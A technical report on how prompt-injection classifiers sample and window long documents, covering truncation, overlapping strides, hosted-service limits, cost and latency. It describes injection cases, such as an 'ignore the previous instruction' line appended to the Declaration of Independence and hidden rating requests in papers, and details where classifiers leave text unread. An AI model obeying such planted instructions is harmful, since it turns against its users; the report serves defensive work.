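# Sampling untrusted text for safety classifiers on long documents

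## Untrusted text and the classifiers that check it

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for an attack or a policy violation before or while another model uses it. Developers put these classifiers in front of applications built on large language models because those applications take in a lot of unvetted text, such as web pages, emails, uploaded papers, code, and the output of other programs. Text from a source that neither the user nor the developer controls is called untrusted content. It can contain instructions that a language model may follow. The classifier is meant to catch those instructions first, but it may read only part of a long document.

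### One request

A user might ask an application to summarise a 20,000-token report on a website. Tokens are the units in which language models process text. According to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, they range from a single character to a full word and average about three-quarters of an English word, so the report has roughly 15,000 words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the report would fill about 50 pages.

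The application fetches the report, converts it to plain text and passes it to the classifier, which returns a score. If the score is too high, the application refuses the request. Otherwise, it joins the report to its own instruction (such as "provide a concise summary of the following passage") and sends the result to the main model, the language model that does the user's task and that the classifier protects. The main model reads everything and writes the summary.

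The weak point is where the developer's instruction is joined to the data. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as ordinary string concatenation, with the instruction first and the data straight after it. The main model receives a single run of tokens and cannot reliably tell the developer's instruction from a sentence in the data worded like one. In the paper's example, the data is the Declaration of Independence with an extra line near the end telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and print the word "Injected". The model prints the word instead of a summary.

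An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions placed in untrusted content so that a model reading it follows them. The attacker never types anything into the application and only needs to control some text that the application will later fetch. *Prompt Injection Scanner*, the documentation for a detector from the security company Protect AI, lists the usual routes: web pages that a chatbot browses, emails that an assistant reads and answers, and documents in a database that the application searches. People already do this. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites news reports of researchers who hid requests for a high rating in their submitted papers, in white or tiny type, hoping that a language model would review them.

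The injected passage in the 20,000-token report might be one paragraph. A paragraph is about 100 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb, so the attack would make up about 0.5% of the text.

The main model has to read the whole report anyway, but one reason to use a separate classifier is that a model can recognise an injection and still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark built on web pages, tested fifteen models on detecting injections and, separately, on resisting them. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection as an attack when asked only to detect it. A separate classifier at least gives the application a verdict that it can enforce before the main model starts work.

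Injection also differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety training, and from misuse more generally, in which the user wants harmful help and the text is the user's own. Some classifiers cover only one of these problems, and others cover several. The rest of this report focuses on instructions injected into documents. It also discusses misuse detection where that provides the best evidence on long inputs, since the task of finding a short incriminating passage in a lot of ordinary text is much the same.

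### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the developer documentation for a widely used pair of injection classifiers, reports a score of 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a string that opens by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Real documents often score between these extremes, so the developer picks a threshold, and the application flags every document that scores above it.

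Two kinds of error follow. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the classifier flags. The false negative rate is the share of attacked documents that it fails to flag, and recall is one minus that rate. Here are invented but plausible counts for 1,000 documents, 20 of which contain an injection:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked documents | 15 | 5 | 20 |
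| Harmless documents | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All documents | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, and the false positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. More than three-quarters of the alarms are still false, because harmless documents are so much more common. Jacob and colleagues call this the base rate problem. It is their main argument for judging detectors at very low false positive rates, since the application refuses a user's legitimate request with every false alarm.

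Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Jacob and colleagues ran Meta's first Prompt Guard model on their own benchmark at several thresholds. At the default of 0.5, it caught 22.82% of attacks and flagged 2.91% of harmless inputs; at 0.99988, it caught 12.81% and flagged 1.03%. Applied to the 1,000 documents above, the default would catch about 5 of the 20 attacks with 29 false alarms, and the stricter setting about 3 with 10. On its own tests, Meta had reported that the same model caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A published detection rate therefore depends on the documents used to measure it, and can be much lower on others.

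Larger models also have this trade-off. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was the best overall detector in *BrowseSafe++*, but it still flagged 13.82% to 15.10% of harmless pages, depending on the form in which it received them. At those rates, it would raise about 135 to 148 false alarms on the 980 harmless documents in the table.

When a classifier reads a long document in pieces, its false positive rate is higher per document than per piece, because each piece is another chance for a false alarm.

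### 512 tokens against a million

A language model's context window is all the text it can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of the company's four latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, with a maximum input of 922,000. The 20,000-token report would take up about 2% of that maximum input.

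Many injection classifiers can read far less at once. According to Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, both Llama Prompt Guard 2 classifiers have a context window of 512 tokens, or about 380 English words. The running example is 39 times as long. If a classifier reads only one 512-token stretch of it, its coverage (the share of the document's tokens that it reads at least once) is 2.6%, compared with 100% for the main model.

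Meta advises developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan them in parallel. Each segment is a window, a stretch of consecutive tokens that the classifier reads in one pass. The context window is the most tokens that a model can hold. Forty windows laid end to end would cover the whole report, with the last one nearly empty. The placement of the windows also matters, because a cut between two of them can fall in the middle of an injected passage.

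The input limit comes from the kind of model that developers choose for this job. The larger Prompt Guard 2 has a backbone of 86 million parameters and belongs to the BERT family, small language models that label text rather than write it. A model that small is practical to run on every request. Larger models can also act as classifiers, as GPT-6 Astra did in *BrowseSafe++*. They avoid the 512-token limit, but reading the full text then becomes an obstacle because of the time and money it takes. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens in the context grows.

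Researchers have only recently begun to test injection defences at realistic lengths. As Liu and colleagues point out, most earlier benchmarks used texts of tens to a few hundred tokens, which fit into a single window. Their own documents run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. *MINE* (2026) introduces another long benchmark, with contexts that average 4,032 words, or over 5,000 tokens. A detector with excellent results on the older benchmarks may never have been tested on a document too long for a single window.

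### An early complaint

Users reported the problem before benchmarks measured it. In 2024 gabrieleai, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, posted *Long text is systematically not detected*, about Protect AI's injection detector, a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, which is a descendant of BERT. gabrieleai wrote that the detector would miss an injection placed after almost any Wikipedia article. The post included a sample with several paragraphs about Wikimedia Commons, followed by one line telling the model to ignore its instructions and return a scrap of code.

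The maintainers replied that one reason was the limited context length of BERT models. They planned to experiment with longer windows, but thought it better to handle the problem when the detector runs, using "different truncation techniques". They pointed to LLM Guard, their open-source toolkit, which already did this.

Protect AI has since moved LLM Guard to a second version of the detector. According to its documentation, switching the "match type", the setting that controls how the scanner divides the text, may improve accuracy on longer prompts. But the maintainers' explanation probably does not fit the user's own sample, which is about 285 words long, or roughly 380 tokens at OpenAI's rate, and should fit within the 512-token limit. If it did, the detector processed the injected line and still gave it a low score, and no truncation technique would have helped. The complaint about whole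 Wikipedia articles may well have been a context-length problem, as the maintainers thought, but the two failures look the same from the outside.

### Three causes of a miss

An injected passage can get past a classifier because the classifier never received it. Suppose the application sends only the first 512 tokens of a report for scoring, and the attacker's paragraph is on page 30. The classifier returns a low score, which is correct for the text it received. Training a better classifier wouldn't help, because it still wouldn't receive the paragraph. The application would need to send more of the report or choose excerpts in a way the attacker can't predict.

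A classifier can also give a low score to an injection that it has read in full. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three detectors on instructions with harmless wording embedded in an ordinary document. These instructions are injections because they divert the model from its task, but nothing in them sounds dangerous. Protect AI's second detector gave them 0.070, the larger Prompt Guard 2 gave 0.005 and the smaller one 0.003. The paper also varied the amount of text around such instructions from zero to 600 characters. At about four characters per token, that is at most about 150 tokens, which fits well inside the window, so unread text can't explain the low scores. The Prompt Guard 2 score stayed near zero at every length, while the surrounding text made the instructions harder for Protect AI's detector to detect.

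This is partly by design. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to flag explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and dropped the previous version's "injection" label because it was too broad to be useful. A polite request in the middle of a report falls outside that target if it doesn't mention earlier instructions. Another possible factor is what Liu and colleagues call context dilution, in which a large amount of harmless text weakens the signal from a small hostile part. They found that several defences got worse as they added harmless text to the same attacked paper, though they note that their experiment does not identify the mechanism.

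The last possibility is that the classifier scores the passage high and the application still lets the document through. This can happen when the classifier reads in windows, because the application then needs an aggregation rule to combine many scores into one. Say that 39 of the report's 40 windows score 0.02 and the window with the injection scores 0.98. The average is 0.044, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the application lets the report through. Using the highest score instead would have stopped the report, but a false alarm in any one window would then flag the whole document.

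A developer who keeps the window scores can tell why an injected passage was missed. If no window contains the passage, the classifier did not receive it. If a window contains it but scored below the threshold, the cause is the classifier or perhaps the way the cut divided the passage. If that window scored above the threshold and the document still passed, the cause is the aggregation rule. An application that stores only one final score per document loses this information, and so does a benchmark that reports only one false negative rate.

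## How long documents are cut before classification

A classifier that accepts 512 tokens can't read a 20,000-token report at once, so the developer has to drop most of the text, send it in many pieces, or reject the report. This choice determines how much of the report the classifier reads and whether it receives an injected paragraph whole, in part, or not at all.

### The beginning, or both ends

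The simplest method is truncation, which keeps the first part of a document and discards the rest. If a program keeps only the first 512 tokens of a 50-page, 20,000-token report, the classifier processes 2.56% of the text, or about a page and a quarter. This usually happens without a warning. The classifier returns a score as it would for a short text, and the score doesn't show how much of the report was discarded.

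A developer can also keep the beginning and the end, say 256 tokens of each. Coverage is still 2.56%, but the classifier now receives an injection in the last lines, as in the Declaration of Independence example and gabrieleai's sample. Joining the two ends runs half a sentence from page 1 into half a sentence from page 50. Scoring the ends as two separate windows avoids this, and with 512 tokens each, coverage doubles to 5.12%.

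Reading only the start and end of a document can look more effective in tests than it would be against real attackers, who can put an injection anywhere. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) describes BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, as placing its attack strings at the start, middle or end of a text. On a test built that way, a classifier that reads only the two ends would receive every injection placed at the start or end, however long the document was.

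### Adjoining and overlapping windows

The developer can cover the whole document by laying 40 windows end to end. The stride, the number of tokens between the starts of successive windows, then equals the window width. The last window holds only 32 tokens, but starting it 480 tokens earlier fills it without adding another window.

The chunks now cover the whole document, but one of the 39 cuts splits the 100-token injected paragraph at about 19% of the positions where it could appear. The classifier then scores the two fragments separately. The first might contain an instruction to the model to disregard its task, and the second a request to email the report to some address, which looks like office correspondence on its own. One fragment always keeps at least half of the paragraph, which may be enough for a high score, but the developer can't count on that.

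Overlapping windows deal with this by using a stride smaller than the width. At a stride of 256, each window repeats the second half of the one before, and the report takes 78 windows. The classifier reads nearly every token twice, so the computation roughly doubles.

How much overlap is enough depends on the length of the passage. Call the window width *w*, the stride *s* and the length of the passage *m*, all in tokens, with *m* no larger than *w*. Suppose the passage starts at token *a*. A window that starts at token *b* contains the whole passage if it starts no later than the passage (*b* ≤ *a*) and ends no earlier (*b* + *w* ≥ *a* + *m*). So *b* must lie between *a* + *m* − *w* and *a*, which leaves *w* − *m* + 1 consecutive positions where a suitable window could start. Windows start every *s* tokens. One of them is certain to land in that run of positions, wherever the passage sits,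 if

*s* ≤ *w* − *m* + 1.

For example, with windows of 10 tokens and a passage of 4, the largest safe stride is 7. At a stride of 8, the windows start at tokens 0, 8, 16 and so on (counting from 0). No window contains all of a passage on tokens 7 to 10, because the first window ends at token 9 and the second starts at token 8.

For 512-token windows at a stride of 256, the condition guarantees that at least one window contains the whole of any passage of up to 257 tokens, or about 190 words. Adjoining windows with no overlap guarantee this only for a single token. The table gives the largest stride that protects a passage of each length, and the number of windows the 20,000-token report needs at that stride.

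| Longest passage certain to stay whole | Largest stride | Windows for the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 512 | 40 |
| 100 tokens | 413 | 49 |
| 257 tokens | 256 | 78 |
| 400 tokens | 113 | 174 |
| 500 tokens | 13 | 1,501 |

Protecting the 100-token paragraph takes only nine more windows than using no overlap. A stride of half the window width, a natural default, protects longer passages too. Protecting passages nearly as long as the window takes an impractical number of windows, and is probably unnecessary. At a stride of 256, a passage longer than 257 tokens still has at least 257 consecutive tokens in one window, since the guarantee applies to any 257-token stretch of it. That should be enough for most classifiers that can recognise the passage at all.

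The condition is purely geometric. It guarantees that the classifier receives the passage whole and promises nothing about the score.

Some developers cut documents at the ends of sentences or paragraphs instead of after a fixed number of tokens. This keeps sentences whole without overlap between chunks, but an injection that runs over several sentences can still be split, and the attacker controls the paragraph breaks in the injected text.

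### Selected windows and refusals

The developer can send more than one window without sending all 40. Four windows would cover 2,048 tokens, or 10.24% of the report. The developer can choose the windows by fixed position, at random so that the attacker can't predict them, or by content.

Applications also select text by its source, sometimes without anyone thinking of this as sampling. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safety filters that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells to developers, lets them tag part of a prompt. In the example in AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filter checks only the tagged user input for attacks. This is useful because a developer's own instructions can resemble an attack. But if a developer tagged the user's question and forgot to tag a fetched report, the filter would check none of the report.

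Classifying only selected passages doesn't reduce security when the main model receives the same passages. This is common in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where an application splits documents into short passages, searches for those relevant to the user's question and sends only these to the main model. A classifier placed after the search can read everything the main model will read, and the rest of the document can't do any harm in that request. When the task is to summarise a whole report, the main model reads all of it, so a classifier that reads only a selection can miss harmful text.

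The developer can also refuse input that is too long. Neither the classifier nor the main model then reads the report, so the attack fails, but the user gets no summary. If the application refuses every document above 512 tokens, its false positive rate on harmless documents longer than that is 100%.

### How fifteen detectors handle long input

In practice, truncation is the most common treatment. Liu re-evaluated fifteen injection detectors and ran each one as its model card, the documentation published with a model, describes. The settings fall into four groups, shown here with the coverage that they would give on the 20,000-token report:

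| Treatment of long input | Detectors | Window | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Protect AI v1, v2 and v2-small; JasperLS; TestSavant-L; PIGuard; Prismor | 512 | 2.56% |
| Truncation | Wolf Defender; Horizon-Labs; Qualifire Sentinel; Sentinel v2 | 2,048 | 10.24% |
| Separate segments | Prompt Guard 1; both Prompt Guard 2 models | 512 | 100% |
| Overlapping windows | Sheltron | 1,024, stride 768 | 100% |

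Eleven of the fifteen detectors truncate their input. For the four that read everything, Liu took the highest window score as the score of the whole input. A developer can use any of the eleven with a program that first cuts the text into windows, as Protect AI's toolkit LLM Guard does for its own detector. But a developer who downloads one and follows the same settings will classify only the opening of each document.

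Sheltron's configuration illustrates the stride condition. Its 1,024-token windows at a stride of 768 overlap by 256 tokens, as do 512-token windows at a stride of 256. Both configurations therefore have the same guarantee of 257 tokens (1,024 − 768 + 1). But Sheltron's needs only 26 windows for the report instead of 78, and it processes about 26,400 tokens instead of 39,700, because wider windows repeat less text for the same guarantee.

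Truncation can also damage the classifier's own instructions. Prismor is a small generative model that receives the text inside a chat template, which ends with a marker that opens the model's turn to answer. Its model card gives a method that truncates the entire prompt at 512 tokens, which cuts off that marker when the input is long. A developer who followed the card exactly would get scores from a malformed prompt whenever the input was too long. Liu shortened only the text, so the template stayed intact.

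Even models with large input limits may be given truncated text. Liu also tested two general language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, as judges and gave them at most 6,000 characters of each text. At four characters per token, that is about 1,500 tokens, or 7.5% of the report.

### What hosted services do with the excess

Companies also offer injection detection as a hosted service. The application sends text to the provider and receives a verdict, and the provider sets how much text it accepts. The 20,000-token report has about 80,000 characters.

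Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, in an edition from the service's preview period, lists limits for Prompt Shields of 10,000 characters for the user's prompt and 10,000 in total for up to five documents. The report is eight times too long. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, also from the preview, says longer input is rejected and warns developers that they "will encounter an error". TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway (a program that sits between applications and model providers), also warns that longer prompts fail unless something splits them first.

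Gateways do that splitting. The open-source gateway LiteLLM cuts text above 10,000 characters at word boundaries and sends each piece to Azure separately, according to LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*. The report would take eight or nine calls. If Azure flags any piece, LiteLLM blocks the whole request and sends no further pieces. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a similar design for the AISIX gateway, which never truncates the text. AISIX makes its calls one after another, with no limit on their number or total time, so the delay grows with the document's length.

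LiteLLM splits long prompts into pieces of 10,000 characters and cuts only between words. A cut can still fall in the middle of an injected instruction, and LiteLLM describes no overlap between pieces, so its claim to analyse long prompts "without breaking words or losing context" is too strong about context. The risk is smaller than with 512-token windows because longer pieces need far fewer cuts. A 400-character paragraph would straddle a cut at less than 4% of its possible positions.

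According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the service's maximum was 2,000 tokens for all filters in May 2025, 10,000 for injection detection that July, and 65,536 in August 2026. The 2,000-token limit would have covered a tenth of the report, and the 10,000-token limit half of it. The current limit is three times the report's length, but only about 7% of the 922,000 tokens that GPT-6 Astra accepts.

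Model Armor's handling of longer text has also changed. In an older edition of its documentation, from when the limit was 2,000 tokens, Google Cloud warned that detection was less accurate above the limit and that the service returned no error. Google Cloud now says that the filter still returns MATCH_FOUND if it detects an attack in text that is too long. Otherwise, it returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED instead of NO_MATCH_FOUND, with a message that the text exceeded the token limit. The filter evidently scans at least some over-long text, since it can find a match, but Google Cloud doesn't specify which part.

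An application that only looks for MATCH_FOUND would treat a skipped check as a pass, and could let through an attack that the filter had detected. Model Armor accepts exclusion rules, which are lists of words and patterns that suppress known false alarms, but it applies them only to the first 130,000 tokens. If the input is longer than that and the filter finds a match that no rule covers in this first part, Google Cloud also returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED. The application therefore needs its own way to handle skipped checks, either by refusing the document or by splitting it and sending the pieces again.

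Model Armor also skips files above 4 MB. LiteLLM, which can pass attachments to Model Armor, blocks requests with oversized documents by default, but changing one setting lets the documents through unscanned. What happens to these files therefore doesn't depend on the quality of the detector.

Google Cloud sets no token limit on text that an application streams to Model Armor in chunks in real-time mode. When text arrives in separate requests, however, Model Armor inspects each prompt on its own and keeps no conversation history, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. If a developer splits a long report across several requests, Model Armor therefore judges each piece without the context of the others.

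How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails handles long documents is less clear, because AWS describes its limits mainly as rates. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) covers transactions and "text units" per second. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a newer call that returns a score between 0 and 1 for prompt attacks and lets the application decide how to respond. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Quotas* lists only one limit for this call, 1,500 requests a minute. Neither page gives a maximum length or explains whether the service would reject, skip or scan text beyond it.

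A rate limit doesn't show whether a service classifies the whole document. Developers can partly check this with the older ApplyGuardrail call. According to AWS, its response includes the number of units each policy processed, which developers can compare with the length of the text they sent. With any service, they can also put a known test string in the last paragraph of a long harmless document and see whether the verdict changes.

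### What a cut removes

A window can contain the whole injected passage and still lack the context needed to recognize it as an attack. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) gives the example of "Delete all previous output", which is ordinary documentation in a disk utility's manual but an injection in a news article that an assistant has fetched for its user. The paper introduces a detector called secureRAG and tests it on sentences of this kind.

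A language model with 35 billion parameters wrote 120 pairs of passages for the test. Both passages in a pair contain an identical imperative sentence, which is legitimate documentation in the passage labeled safe and hijacks the assistant in the one labeled malicious. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it labels both passages correctly, so one that judged the shared sentence alone would score zero because it would give both passages the same label.

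Rai compared secureRAG with five alternatives. It has about 0.5 billion parameters and takes both the user's question and the passage as input. The keyword filter and the three published classifiers received the passage without the question.

| Classifier | Pairs with both labels right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| secureRAG | 90 of 120 | 75.0% |
| Protect AI's second detector | 65 | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, Meta's general safety classifier | 32 | 26.7% |
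| Keyword filter | 21 | 17.5% |
| secureRAG's base model before fine-tuning | 14 | 11.7% |
| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 11 | 9.2% |

Rai reads the table as evidence for giving a detector the user's question, but the second row matters more for how documents are cut. Protect AI's detector never received the question and still got 65 pairs right, which it could only do by using the text around the shared sentence. If a cut had separated the sentence from that text, the detector could not have gotten those pairs right. In the last row, Prompt Guard flagged most of the malicious passages but also most of the harmless ones, which shows that reading the surrounding text isn't enough if the classifier uses it poorly.

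It is uncertain how well the results carry over to real documents. The passages are synthetic, and secureRAG trained on other texts from the same generator, which gives it an advantage unrelated to the user's question. The labels are also less reliable than they look. A second model, with 120 billion parameters, relabelled all of the data without seeing the original labels, and its disagreements broke up roughly half of the pairs. Rai kept these pairs in the test, arguing that the way they were constructed makes the labels reliable. It is equally possible that many of the passages are ambiguous even to a large model that has the full text and the question. Rai also cut no windows, so the test shows that the surrounding text matters but not how many tokens of it a classifier needs.

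Overlap between windows can keep a passage of known length intact, but it helps little when the relevant context is far away. The fact that a page belongs to a software manual, for example, may appear only in the title, 15,000 tokens earlier. Wider windows include more of the surrounding text but risk the context dilution that Liu and colleagues describe. The extra text can also mislead the classifier. Rai cites a 2025 study by She and colleagues in which adding harmless retrieved documents changed Llama Guard's verdicts in roughly 8% to 11% of cases.

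A remedy that takes less compute is to attach information to every window, such as the document's title, its source or the user's question. Sheltron accepts a marker for the source of a text. When Liu marked the outputs of an agent's tools as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false positive rate on harmless outputs fell from 28.6% to 10.6% on one benchmark. The rate rose to 26.0% when the user's request was added as well, a use that Sheltron's developers don't document. Developers therefore have to test any added information with their particular classifier. Each added token also leaves one fewer for the document in a 512-token window.

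## What it costs to read the whole document

A classifier can read all of a long document if the developer pays for the computation and the user waits for the result. The computation and the wait have to be calculated separately, because extra hardware shortens the wait without reducing the computation.

### Windows, work and delay

Take a document of *L* tokens, a window width of *w* and a stride of *s*. If the document is longer than one window, the number of windows is

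*n* = 1 + ⌈(*L* − *w*) / *s*⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The first window covers *w* tokens, and each later one adds *s* new tokens until the document runs out. The total work is *n* × *w* tokens, if the program pads the last window to full width.

The formula gives 40 adjoining 512-token windows for the 20,000-token report, or 20,480 tokens to process. At a stride of 256, it gives 78 windows, or 39,936 tokens. For long documents, the total is close to *L* × *w* / *s*.

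Token counts understate how much computation very wide windows need. Most of these classifiers are transformers, which compare the tokens in a window with one another, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the window's width. Reading all 20,000 tokens in one pass takes up to 400 million comparisons, while reading them in 40 separate windows takes about 10.5 million. Comparisons are only part of the computation, so the difference in total computation is much smaller than that ratio.

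The delay depends on how many windows the hardware can process at once. If a batch holds *k* windows and takes *t* seconds, then

delay = ⌈*n* / *k*⌉ × *t*.

Meta reports that on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the larger Prompt Guard 2 model classifies 512 tokens in 92.4 milliseconds and the smaller one in 19.3. The table applies these times to the report, assuming that each GPU processes one window at a time. The results are calculated and were not measured on a real document.

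| Model | Stride | Windows | One GPU | Eight GPUs | One GPU per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 512 | 40 | 3.70 s | 0.46 s | 0.09 s |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 256 | 78 | 7.21 s | 0.92 s | 0.09 s |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 512 | 40 | 0.77 s | 0.10 s | 0.02 s |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 256 | 78 | 1.51 s | 0.19 s | 0.02 s |

Meta recommends scanning long inputs in parallel, which cuts the wait from 3.7 seconds to under a tenth of a second but requires 40 GPUs. A single GPU can also process several windows as one batch, which takes longer than processing a single window. Developers have to measure how much longer on their own hardware.

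A busy service also has to handle many documents at once. Each report takes the larger model 3.7 GPU-seconds, however the developer spreads the windows. At 50 reports a second, the larger model would keep about 185 GPUs constantly busy, and the smaller model 39. Batching should reduce both numbers, perhaps by a lot.

The smaller model is faster but catches fewer attacks. At a 1% false positive rate on Meta's private English benchmark, the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one 88.7%, so out of 1,000 attacks the larger would miss 25 and the smaller 113. The gap is wider in other languages because the smaller model's base had no multilingual training. Meta suggests the smaller model for developers who have limited resources and only need English. A later section covers probes and cascades, which also reduce the compute per token.

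### A budget of 100 milliseconds

Whether 3.7 seconds is too long depends on the application. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Uber runs in production on messages to and from customer-facing agents. Users wait for it twice, before the agent starts and before they see the reply. The developers therefore set its time limit as a fixed fraction of the application's own response time, which meant that 90% of calls had to finish in under 100 milliseconds.

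The system met the target. At loads of 5 to 50 requests a second on a single accelerator, median latency was between 19.43 and 25.34 milliseconds, and the 90th percentile was between 57.30 and 61.08. The 99th percentile rose from 76.77 to 104.15 milliseconds, crossing 100 at 30 requests a second. These figures exclude network and application time.

These times are shorter than the 92.4 milliseconds Meta gives for Prompt Guard 2, although Uber's classifier is far larger, with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The hardware may differ, but much of the speed comes from how Uber serves the model. The model outputs a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of the input tokens are in a preamble of instructions and policy shared by all requests, so the servers can process it once and reuse the result.

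A long document would remove most of that advantage. A 900-token preamble, for example, would be only about 4% of an input that included the 20,000-token report, and the servers would have to process the rest from scratch. Uber's measurements show that a large classifier can answer a short message within a tight budget, but they don't apply to whole documents. Pal and colleagues also exclude indirect prompt injection from their threat model, since the classifier doesn't check the agent's tool results.

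Uber's system rejects any input longer than 4,096 tokens before the GPU does any work, so that a few huge prompts can't slow down the others. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 85.7% were under 1,000 tokens and 2.1% exceeded the cap. Rejecting 2.1% may be tolerable for a chat service. But the 20,000-token report is nearly five times the cap, and an application built to summarise such reports would reject most of its traffic under the same rule.

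With 100 milliseconds and one A100, a developer could run the larger Prompt Guard 2 on one window of the report, covering 2.56% of it, or the smaller one on five windows, covering 12.8%. Eight GPUs running the smaller model could process all 40 adjoining windows in 96.5 milliseconds, leaving only 3.5 milliseconds for the network. Staying within the budget would be even harder with a remote service. Pal and colleagues tried closed models through the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, but network and serving overhead prevented the models from consistently meeting the target, even with short inputs.

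### Prices by the character

Hosted services charge by the amount of text. Microsoft charges for Prompt Shields per text record of up to 1,000 characters, according to its price list, *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane*. It rounds up, so 7,500 characters count as eight records. A 100,000-character document, or about 25,000 tokens, is 100 records.

The price of a record is less certain. Microsoft treats its listed prices as estimates that vary with the customer's agreement, the purchase date and the exchange rate. Turbo360, which sells cost-management software for Azure, puts the standard rate at $0.38 per 1,000 records, and LiteLLM uses the same number in a sample configuration. Neither source is Microsoft, so the dollar amounts below are provisional. At that rate, the document costs 3.8 cents to check, and a million documents like it cost $38,000. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*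 (Zarfati, 2023) announced a price of $0.75 per 1,000 records when the service entered public preview. At that price, checking the document would have cost 7.5 cents.

Splitting the document can add to the bill because Azure rounds each request up to a whole number of records. LiteLLM ends its pieces at word boundaries, slightly short of the 10,000-character limit, so 100,000 characters may need an eleventh piece, which would bring the total to 101 records. Smaller pieces waste more because rounding adds a larger share to each one. Azure would bill a piece of 2,048 characters, about the size of a 512-token window, as three records, and the whole document as 146. Overlapping the 10,000-character pieces by half would take 19 calls and 190 records, which would cost 7.2 cents.

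LiteLLM stops sending pieces to Azure after one is flagged, so Azure doesn't charge for the rest. This saves very little, because the classifier still has to read harmless documents to the end. Suppose that each document is split into ten pieces, that 2% of documents contain an injection, which is equally likely to be in any piece, and that Azure catches every injection. The average document then takes 9.91 calls instead of 10.

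A small open classifier is much cheaper. Groq, which runs open models for other developers, charges $0.03 per million input tokens for the smaller Prompt Guard 2, according to its *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*. The 100,000-character document would cost 0.075 cents at four characters per token, or 0.086 cents at the 3.5 characters that Anthropic assumes when it estimates the cost of moderation. That is roughly a fiftieth of the Azure price, though the detector is different and the developer has to split the document. When reading a document costs less than a tenth of a cent, price alone is rarely a good reason to leave text unread. Delay is a better reason, though price also matters for hosted services at high volume.

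Hosted checks can also be slow. API7's sample configuration for the AISIX gateway allows each call to Azure up to three seconds, so the report's eight consecutive calls could take almost 24 seconds without any of them timing out.

### Agents that read the same text again

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. At each step, the application usually sends the main model the whole conversation so far, including all earlier tool results. A classifier that checks every request in full therefore rereads the first result at every later step.

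Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, the results are equally long, and scanning one result costs one unit. Scanning each result once, when it arrives, costs 20 units. Rescanning the whole history at each step costs

1 + 2 + … + 20 = (20 × 21) / 2 = 210 units.

If the classifier rescans everything after each new result, *N* results require *N*(*N* + 1)/2 result scans, so the work grows with the square of the number of results. At the $0.38 rate, with 8,000 characters per result, the session costs about 6 cents if the classifier scans each result once and 64 cents if it rescans everything.

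Gateways are prone to this because they receive complete requests and have to work out which text is new. AISIX's "latest_turn" setting makes its moderation check skip any history that the main model has already answered. By default, the check covers only user messages, so a developer who wants it to cover new tool results has to change a second setting.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has a similar gap. Its input checks are meant for user input and run only on the first agent in a workflow, so a web page that an agent fetches later needs a separate check. Both defaults keep costs down partly by skipping the text most likely to contain an indirect injection.

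If the application scans each result only once and lets one through while the classifier is unavailable, no later scan will correct the mistake. The application therefore needs to record which results the classifier has read and scan the others later. The classifier also never receives two results together, so it can miss instructions split between them. Including the last 256 tokens of the previous result in each new scan would help when the two parts are next to each other, and would add 4,864 tokens over the 20 results.

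### Stored verdicts

Many users may ask about the same page, so an application can store the classifier's verdict instead of running the classifier again. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a library of safety checks, does this for NVIDIA's own safety models. According to NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache*, the library collapses runs of whitespace in a prompt, then looks for an exact match among earlier prompts. It deletes the least frequently used entries to make room for new ones.

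Exact matching works well for a PDF that thousands of people open, but not for a live web page, where a new date or view counter changes the text every time. Storing a verdict for each window helps if the change is near the end of the document. But one word added at the top shifts all the later text, so none of the report's 40 windows would match its stored copy. Cutting at paragraph ends would confine the change to one piece, but the pieces would vary in length.

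A stored verdict is valid only for the input that produced it. If the classifier also receives the user's question, as Rai's secureRAG does, two people who ask different questions about the same report can't share a verdict. A new version of the classifier needs a new cache. The application should look up verdicts by the text, not by the web address, because whoever controls the page can change it after the classifier has approved it. If the classifier misses an injection, every identical copy passes until the application deletes the stored verdict.

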